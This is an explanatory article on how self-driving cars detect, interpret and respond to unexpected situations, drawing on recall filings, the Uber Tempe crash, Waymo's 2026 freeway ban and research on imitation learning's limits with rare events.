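# How self-driving cars handle unexpected situations, and whether recognising novelty is part of driving

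## How does a self-driving car learn to drive, and what counts as an unexpected situation?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The sensors are cameras, often combined with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Companies call very different products self-driving, and the main difference is whether a person still has to watch the road.

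With driver assistance, a person remains responsible for driving, even when the car holds its lane and speed. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US road safety regulator, describes levels 0 to 2 with the words "you drive, you monitor". Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" belongs in this group because, despite its name, it needs constant human supervision, as Senator Edward J. Markey's office noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the industry. At level 3, the system drives while a person stays ready to take over on request. At levels 4 and 5, the system drives and the people on board are passengers.

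SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines these levels, uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for levels 3 to 5, where the hardware and software can together perform the whole driving task. The best-known driverless service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo reports more than 200 million miles of autonomous driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Unexpected events are harder to handle in driverless cars because there is no driver on board to catch what the software misses.

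### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into four stages. Perception uses raw sensor readings to identify and locate things such as a cyclist ahead on the right, a lane edge or a red light. Prediction estimates what moving objects will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. For example, if the cyclist is approaching a parked van, perception locates both, prediction estimates that the cyclist will probably swing out, planning chooses a lower speed to keep the car behind the cyclist, and control applies the brakes gently.

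In a modular system, engineers build each stage separately. This makes faults easier to trace, but information gets lost between the stages, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Developers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner never receives whatever perception leaves out. An object that fits none of the system's categories may reach the planner under the wrong label or not at all.

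An end-to-end model is a single learned system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. Early versions turned a camera image directly into a steering command. The term has since broadened, and Guan and colleagues apply it to systems with recognisable internal parts, as long as developers train those parts together towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's model is one such system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, while a slower vision-language model, which processes images and text, interprets rare and complicated scenes. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate validation layer then checks that path.

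Tesla and the startup Wayve present their systems as single networks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that both sides exaggerate the contrast. The argument is fairly persuasive because Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

### Learning by imitation

Much of the skill in these models comes from imitation learning. Developers record what a car's sensors detect at each moment and what the driver does next. During training, the model receives the sensor data from one moment and outputs an action. The training program measures the difference between that action and the driver's, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model drives much as the recorded drivers did in similar situations. For example, it may brake when a cyclist approaches a parked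 van because it has learned a statistical pattern linking similar views to braking, even though nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

Copying human drivers has limits even on ordinary streets. The same view of a crossroads can call for turning left or driving straight on, so researchers began to supply the navigation command as an extra input. Drift is harder to fix. A small error puts the car slightly off the line a human would have held, and the recordings contain few examples of recovering from there, so the next action is likely to be worse and the errors compound. ChauffeurNet, an influential imitation-based system, added artificially disturbed driving to the training examples so that the model also learned how to recover.

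Companies no longer rely only on recordings of human driving. Waymo also trains its model in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's actions. The company's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data. Whatever their source, the examples cover a range of situations, some common and some rare. The training distribution is this range together with how often each situation appears.

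### Where the car may drive, and who helps it

Every driverless service also has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. In an August statement for California's regulators, Waymo (2026) listed freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits. Electrek (2026) reported that the approval covers 18 counties, day and night, in rain, fog and hail, and that the only real exclusion is widespread snow or ice.

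An ODD of this sort describes conditions but specifies little about events, so a car that meets a brass band marching down a dry street at noon is still inside its ODD. Most of the unexpected situations discussed here therefore happen where the car is allowed to drive. If the car leaves its ODD or a component fails, the system needs a fallback. For a driverless car, that means reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state, such as on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

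Before it comes to that, the car can often call on remote assistance, people at a distance who answer its questions or suggest a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a system in which the car starts the exchange, its software can reject the advice, and nobody watches the vehicles continuously. In February the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Tesla, by contrast, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven companies that the office questioned would disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difficult driving the software does itself.

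Phil Koopman has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he regards remote assistance as essential to safety whenever something unusual turns up, rather than as optional advice. Remote assistance works only if the system recognises that it needs help.

### Five ways for a street to be unexpected

Researchers often call unusual driving situations corner cases or edge cases. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by where the oddity lies in the camera data: in some pixels, across the whole image, in one object, in the scene, or in a sequence of images over time. Sorting them by what has changed on the street is more useful for thinking about what a driver has to do. The examples here are invented.

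- An unfamiliar object. A carnival float in the shape of a lobster stands overnight in the right-hand lane.
- Familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. Residents have parked two cars nose to nose across their road to close it for a party.
- Familiar things behaving oddly. A man walks backwards down the cycle lane, filming a friend on a skateboard.
- A normal rule suspended by a person or an event. The light is green, but a race marshal has a palm raised because runners are about to cross.
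- Conditions outside the ODD. Snow settles across a city whose driverless service has no approval for it.

Real situations often belong to more than one of these. The lobster is conspicuous, but in the party and the race, a perception system could label every object correctly and the car could still do the wrong thing. Koopman describes two cases that each involve a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". It matters whether the training data contains the combination, since any respectable set will contain all three objects.

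People are also poor judges of what will be unexpected for a machine. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam among their anomalies, but Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) point out in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that BMW and Daimler have offered level 3 systems that work only in traffic jams. They propose defining a corner case by the data instead. Let *x* be what the sensor records and *y* the correct label for it. The pair is a corner case if *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *P* is the distribution of the examples collected for training. Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once developers have trained the system on enough examples of it.

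The definition is clear and works well for strange objects and weather, but less well for the man walking backwards and the race marshal. This is because it treats one sensor sample at a time, and the meaning of those scenes depends on what happened a moment earlier or on knowledge that no single image contains. Schmidt and colleagues leave the time dimension to future work.

### Outside the distribution, or in it and too rare

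Koopman distinguishes two reasons a situation can be missing from the training data. If a company collects data only on sunny days, rain is outside the training distribution, or out-of-distribution (OOD), and more sunny driving would not supply it. Suppose the company then adds days of steady rain. A road that is still damp after the rain has stopped lies between the two clusters of data, and a model may treat it arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, and the model has nothing to extrapolate from.

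Other situations belong to the distribution but are too rare to have come up. Koopman compares them to a lottery's grand prize. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay has about a third of one per cent chance of finding a grand prize, since the odds are 1 in 292,201,338 per ticket. Yet the grand prize is the part of the lottery that matters most. Similarly, an oil patch on a dry, sunny street is part of sunny-day driving, but a company could collect data on sunny days for years without recording one.

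A company can collect more experience of rain by sending cars out in it, but nobody knows what to look for when the gap is rare events. There are a great many kinds of these, known as the long tail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring at random once in 100 million miles on average. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February, would meet about 400 such events every week. After 200 million miles, it would have met each kind twice on average, but about 1,350 kinds not at all.

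The two reasons affect the model in the same way, because in both cases it has had little or nothing to learn from. Koopman therefore counts as an edge case anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, even if people find it common. Koopman's own team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones. Koopman also holds that any mistake made without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. That seems too broad, because it makes the term circular and leaves no word for a model's failure on something it had plenty of chances to learn.

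### Noticing, understanding and responding

Koopman describes driving towards a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with a gap between them wide enough to drive through. Something about the scene felt wrong, so Koopman slowed down, looked again, and saw that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a cable leash that stretched across the gap and was too thin to see.

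To handle an unexpected situation, a self-driving car has to notice that something is unusual, work out what it means, and respond well. Research on artificial agents in changing environments makes similar divisions. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, Thai, Soni and colleagues (2023) wanted agents to "detect, characterize and accommodate novelties", and tested theirs on Monopoly games whose rules changed. *AI Autonomy* (2022), a paper on agents that keep learning after deployment, links the last two steps, with the agent basing its plan of action on its description of the new thing. A vague description may therefore limit how specific the plan can be.

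The three don't have to come in that order, and each can occur without the others. Koopman slowed down before understanding anything about a leash. A car that stops and calls for help may have noticed a great deal without understanding any of it. Conversely, a model trained on many examples of race marshals could respond correctly to a raised palm without detecting anything unusual.

An unusual scene doesn't by itself mean that the car has made a mistake, so Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) assess the scene and the car's action together in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. They wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them derived from documented incidents, and gave each one a right and a wrong response. If a stop sign is only a picture on a billboard, the car should carry on rather than brake. If firefighters have run a hose full of water across the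 lane, the car should stop, and the typical error is to mistake the hose for debris and drive over it.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* that neural networks trained on large amounts of driving data perform well in routine traffic but often struggle in novel situations. Why does skill in routine traffic not carry over to novel situations? And is recognising novelty part of driving, as it seems to have been for the driver who slowed down for the dog, or is it a separate safety function that another component can perform for the driving model?

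## What has happened when driverless cars met the unexpected on public roads?

Most of what a driverless car meets is ordinary, and Waymo's overall crash record is good. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Potter mentions both figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, which reports that California has barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. The good record can coexist with the ban because crash figures leave out most of the behaviour that led to the ban.

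### What the crash figures count

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, set out the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the driverless cars' crashes at several levels of severity, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven. For human drivers, they combined police crash records with mileage estimates for the same cities. They weighted the human rate towards the areas where Waymo drives most, and raised the injury figure because people don't report every crash to the police. The percentage then comes from the ratio of the two rates:

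reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, to take a round number, an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with 0.72.

One objection is that Waymo designed the comparison and supplied half of the data. A different comparison, which used liability claims over 25.3 million miles, also found large reductions, but Waymo worked on that one too, with the insurer Swiss Re. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Beating that average is easier than beating a sober, attentive person in a new car.

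Deaths are even harder to compare. A little over one American dies on the roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only two or three deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo has driven. Koopman has long warned against claims about fatalities that rest on so few miles. The gap in injury crashes is probably too large for any of these objections to eliminate, but they make its exact size uncertain.

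For unexpected situations, the bigger limitation is that the figures count only crashes. Both percentages stay the same if a car drives past a school bus's stop arm, or spends a mile in a lane full of road workers, without hitting anyone. Rare situations also make up a tiny share of all miles, so a fleet could handle every one of them badly and still have an excellent average.

Recall filings are a better source for these cases. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA. For Waymo, which owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update rather than a trip to a garage. The company's filings are short, but they describe what the software registered and what the car then did, so readers can ask whether the car failed to detect something, misinterpreted it or responded wrongly in each case.

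### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses but then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained why its cars had sometimes driven past stopped school buses. The company had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then carried on while the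 stop arm was still out.

These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. They then wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do, and a feature meant as a courtesy overrode a legal duty. The buses were not novel either, so a component that checks for unfamiliar images would probably have flagged nothing. The courtesy feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the relevant change was in the software rather than on the street.

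NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about the district's list of 19 incidents and asked whether the company had stopped operating at the times the district had requested.

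The fix does not seem to have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that a new federal inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, opened on 6 November 2026. NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo had finished installing it, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reported. The larger number of violations after the update is limited evidence that it failed, since the fixed software has been on the road for almost a year and the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Even so, continuing violations suggest that the August change was not the only reason Waymo's cars pass school buses.

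### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

This is the clearest case of a car that noticed a hazard, had a roughly correct description of it, and still did the wrong thing. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle but not to a flood, and it is hard to judge the depth of water from its surface. A car that can't tell the two apart risks being hit from behind if it stops for every wide puddle on a fast road, and risks losing control or floating if it carries on. Driving through at reduced speed is a compromise that works only if the water is shallow.

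Waymo's filing doesn't give the software's level of confidence that the water was too deep. It limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where a sudden stop is more dangerous, so the developers may have set the car to favour moving over stopping with that danger in mind. The weakness was probably not new, because the recall of 3,791 vehicles covered all versions of the software back to March 2022.

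On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This first remedy narrowed the ODD but did not change how a car responds to water. In a letter that May, NHTSA said the final remedy was still under development and told the company to file an amended report describing it. Keeping cars away from likely floods is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on somebody predicting the flood. If a water main burst on a dry afternoon, a car could still come to deep water and face the same choice.

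### Cones and closure signs

Freeway construction zones caused Waymo more trouble than buses or floods. They combine familiar objects (cones, signs, lorries, people in bright jackets) with a temporary change to the rules, because people are now working in a lane that was open to traffic the day before.

The first group of events took place in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these events to a failure to recognise the signs. Highway authorities had planned the closures, so a car with an up-to-date list of them could have avoided the ramp even if it misread the sign.

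The second group is harder to classify. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to the software giving too high a priority to other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone is a fault of perception, while recognising it and driving in anyway to avoid another danger is a fault in the software's priorities. Waymo did not say what the other dangers were or which explanation applied to which cars.

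Cars in a driverless fleet are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake as one another. Five cars made the same error in Phoenix on one day, and seven made a similar error in the Bay Area on another. When one person misses a closure sign, the next driver will usually see it, because people are distracted at different moments. But cars running the same software have the same weaknesses, so if one mishandles a scene, the others are likely to mishandle it too until somebody intervenes.

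Waymo paused freeway rides in May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance knowledge of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Because the car slows before the software has determined whether it is in a construction zone, the possibility of an unusual situation is enough to trigger caution.

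All the affected cars had the update by 29 June. Waymo said it first returned to freeways on 25 June, while MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. Phoenix got freeway rides back first, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### November 2026

The problem returned in the autumn. Citing the later recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury.

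Two events attracted the most attention. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter dates these to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts both in the previous week, several days later than Potter does. The later date looks more likely for the Burlingame closure, because it would match the three incidents Waymo recorded on 9 November.

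A Waymo car's attempt to overtake the police is the most instructive of these cases. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the police were running what Californians call a traffic break. One or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This creates a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where a crew can remove debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo car pulled briefly onto the shoulder to get by, and an officer swerved in front to block it.

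Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California. When Hogan first met one, it was confusing, but Hogan slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasonably assuming that an officer weaving about with lights flashing did not want other cars close by. As with Koopman and the dog on its hind legs, the odd behaviour was enough to prompt a safe response, even though the driver did not know what was going on.

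The Waymo car's sensors almost certainly detected the patrol vehicles, since the car steered around them. It is unknown whether the software identified anything unusual about them. The car's behaviour suggests that it treated them as slow traffic with a free shoulder beside it. The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can take place miles from any construction zone, so if the software worked as Waymo described, the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

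Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems as they come, "recall by recall". That can work well for events that keep recurring, because each occurrence supplies more examples and a clearer test. It works less well for the many kinds of rare event, where the next one may resemble the last only in ways that matter to a person. A person understands that a closed ramp, a coned-off lane and a traffic break all mean that someone in authority has put part of the road off limits for a while, but a driving model may treat them as three separate patterns, each needing its own fix.

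### The ban and the two recalls

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state because it said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incursions had come after earlier restrictions and after Waymo's corrective action for the events of 18 May. The DMV's word "recurring" fits 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days better than Waymo's description, reported by Potter, of "largely isolated incidents".

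To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars notice and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and whatever else they may meet within their ODD. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo's cars can still carry passengers on California's surface streets, and the company can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

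Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else too. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the places where *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists freeway service.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first (26E086) concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy ready, so its immediate response, as with the flood recall, was to shrink the ODD, this time by temporarily keeping the cars off freeways. Rivers reported on 30 November that they were still off freeways.

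The second concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Unlike the closed-lane and school-bus recalls, it follows a collision. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the general fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the car obeyed a signal to stop, lost sight of the officer, and moved off.

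If so, the car had detected the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, but wrongly stopped following the instruction when the officer disappeared from view. A human driver knows that a signal to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer. At the moment of the error, the sensor data may have shown a normal scene, with a junction, some traffic and nobody giving directions, which was unusual only because of what had happened in the previous few seconds.

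Waymo finished installing the software update for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Public accounts don't yet show how well the update works.

Another collision less clearly involved novelty. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA recorded that this happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. Nothing in the scene was strange on its own, and driving instructors commonly warn about children behind parked cars. The difficult question is whether the car should have anticipated from its surroundings that a child it could not see might run out. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal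 agency that investigates major transport accidents, have opened investigations.

### The death in Tempe

An older case shows in more detail how a car can detect something and still fail to deal with it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the automated system was driving. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

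The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was some 110 metres away, far enough to stop. The car did not stop, because the software kept changing its classification of her. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber's developers had made no provision for people crossing outside a marked crossing, as Herzberg was.

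The changes of label also disrupted the software's predictions. The software used an object's past positions to estimate where it was heading, but discarded that history whenever the label changed. A person walking steadily across the road therefore appeared as a series of new objects, some of them apparently stationary. The system calculated that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to prevent the car from braking hard for false alarms, so only 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended.

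The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a mobile phone. It also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators. Although the operator's distraction is very important in explaining the death, it is irrelevant to driverless cars, which have no operator to watch the road.

The software's main failure was misinterpreting the scene, which led to a bad response. But it also produced a usable sign that something was wrong. When a classifier changes an object's category several times in a few seconds, it hasn't reliably identified the object, and that alone is a reason to slow down. Nobody had programmed the car to brake in response to this sign. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a change of label, and removed the one-second delay. This was test software from 2018,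 so it is poor evidence of what current systems can do. The case is useful because the NTSB published a second-by-second account of it, which no recall filing provides.

### Glare, fog and dust

Driverless cars can also get into trouble when they can't see clearly. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles after four crashes in which "Full Self-Driving" had been in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

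NHTSA set out to assess whether Tesla's system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Detection is difficult because a driving model will produce a steering angle and a speed even from an image in which part of the road is obscured. If low sun turns a patch of a camera's image white, for example, the image will contain no sign of a person standing in that part of the road. To act safely, the system has to distinguish an empty road from one that its cameras can't see. Radar and lidar can help because glare doesn't affect them in the same way, but Tesla's system relies on cameras.

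Human drivers make this distinction constantly, if imperfectly. Someone dazzled at the top of a hill squints, lowers the visor and eases off the accelerator. They do this because they notice that their view has become worse, and they do not need to identify an object first. This is a form of recognising novelty in the observer rather than in the scene.

A regulator can open an investigation without having found a fault. These crashes are also difficult to compare with the Waymo cases, because a person has to supervise Tesla's system at all times, so each crash also involves a driver who did not take over soon enough.

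### Where the handling failed

In most of these cases, the car detected the important object and the failure came later. The case of the ramp signs in Phoenix is the only fairly clear example of a car not noticing something it needed to.

| Case | What the car had registered | What went wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | The bus, for which it was stopping or had stopped | Calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on | Understanding, then response |
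| Flooded road, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Slowed down but drove in | Response |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | No recognition of the closure signs | Entered construction zones | Noticing |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Other hazards, and perhaps the construction zone | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Noticing or response (Waymo gives both) |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Probably the patrol cars, as obstacles | Tried to overtake on the shoulder | Probably understanding |
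| Officer directing traffic, recall of November 2026 | The officer's directions | Apparently moved off after losing sight of the officer | Understanding over time |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | An object, under changing labels | Found no stable label or path, and braked too late | Understanding, then response |
| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | Under investigation | May not have detected its own reduced visibility | Possibly noticing |

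An alarm for unfamiliar scenes might have helped with the traffic break, and perhaps in Tempe, but it would have added little at the flooded road, where the software had already identified the danger. These cases are a small sample, and a lopsided one, because a car that detects something and then mishandles it leaves a clear record for engineers, while a car that detects nothing may leave no record until a passer-by films it.

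Waymo also left the box headed "Description of the cause" empty in its Part 573 reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. The public knows about the causes only from a few sentences elsewhere on the forms, in which Waymo summarises internal records that outsiders can't check. Those sentences rarely explain why a prediction was wrong or why one priority outranked another, so the classifications in the table could change if Waymo published more.

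Filings are also less likely to include mistakes of excessive caution. A manufacturer has to report a defect that makes a vehicle unsafe, and a car that drives into a closed lane clearly has one. But when Waymo cars stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco, they blocked the streets without driving into anything. A regulator that saw only recalls would think that driverless cars err mainly by not being cautious enough.

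Above all, nobody files a report when a car gets it right, so the failures can't be turned into rates. Waymo's cars must have passed construction zones, waited for school buses and obeyed officers many times. If they had met 1,000 stopped school buses over those weeks, the 12 citations for passing them would mean a failure in about one encounter in 80, which would be alarming. If they had met 100,000, the rate would be about one in 8,000, which might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company left both that rate and its own out of the filing.

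## What do trained driving models do when the scene is new?

Researchers can learn more from a simulator than from recall filings, because they can send the same model down the same street many times, change one thing and count the failures. Many of their findings follow from what imitation learning rewards.

### Why rare situations barely affect training

Imitation learning tries to minimise an average, which researchers call the loss. For *n* recorded moments,

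*L* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Each *d* is the gap between what the driver did at one moment and what the model would do with the same sensor data, such as the squared difference between the two steering angles.

Suppose the recordings contain a million moments, and one of them shows a race marshal holding back traffic at a green light. The model's error is 5 on that moment and 0.01 on every other, so the average error is about 0.010005. Learning to obey the marshal perfectly would lower the average by 0.000005, while ignoring the marshal and reducing the error on ordinary moments by 0.1% would lower it by 0.00001, twice as much.

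Training programs usually process the data in batches. With 256 moments in each batch, the marshal appears in about one batch in 3,900, so the program adjusts the model thousands of times for ordinary streets between appearances. A situation missing from the recordings has no effect on *L*, whether the model would stop for it or drive into it.

Models can still learn rare situations. A large network can memorise single examples, and developers can give the example with the marshal a thousand times the weight in training. But one example isn't enough for a model to learn whether the palm, the jacket or the row of cones was the reason to stop. Developers can also add weight only to events they have thought of and found in the data. Collecting more driving of the same kind adds ordinary and rare moments in the same proportions as before, unless somebody selects what to keep.

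### How small errors lead to unfamiliar places

A car's own mistakes can take it into situations unlike those in its training data, even on an ordinary street. In 2010, the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts *T* steps, and at each step the model makes a mistake with probability *e*, as long as it stays in situations that the human driver it learned from also encountered. If no mistake led to others, the expected number of mistakes would be *eT*.

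In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere the recordings never went, and it then makes a mistake at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 spoils all *T* steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected total is therefore at most

*e* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

In the worst case, the average number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of *T*, the number of decisions. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each decision, *e*, is 0.001 and the car makes ten decisions a second. Ten seconds of driving would produce 0.1 mistakes on average if no mistake led to others, and about 5 in the worst case. Over twenty seconds, the figures are 0.2 and about 20.

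Real models do better than the worst case, but they show the effect when they turn at a junction. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading end-to-end models on turns. Four had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades plans made from positions a human driver actually reached, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of its turns. When all six models drove through turns themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% on average. Inside junctions, one model's plans left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it continued from its own.

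Very small errors could cause failures. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction, the three models they tested failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, but only when the car pointed to one particular side. On straight roads, most of the models corrected their drift, so the worst-case formula is too pessimistic for everyday driving.

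The usual remedy is to let the model drive during training and have a teacher label what it should have done in each situation it reaches. Gao and colleagues used this method to raise a lane-keeping model's pass rate from 51% to 76% in the simulator where they trained it. The training familiarises the model with the results of its own mistakes, but not with obstacles missing from the training, such as a carnival float. An unfamiliar obstacle may also make the car swerve or hesitate, which puts it in an unfamiliar position as well.

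### Right actions for the wrong reasons

A model can match the recorded drivers almost perfectly while relying on the wrong features of the scene. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose every construction site in the training data has a large warning sign in front of it, and the driver always changes lane. "Change lane when the sign appears" and "change lane when something blocks the way" produce the same actions on every recording, so both rules have the same loss. The sign looks the same every time and is easy to detect, so the model may well learn the rule about the sign. Nobody will notice the mistake until a crew forgets to put the sign out, or leaves it by the road after the work has finished.

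In causal confusion, a model treats an effect of the driver's action as its cause. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make a model drive worse when it has more information. In their best-known example, retold in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The real cause of both the braking and the light is a hazard on the road, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. But because the light and the braking go together in the recordings, a model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. When that model drives, it doesn't brake, because the light stays off until it does. A model that can't see the dashboard has to rely on its view of the road instead.

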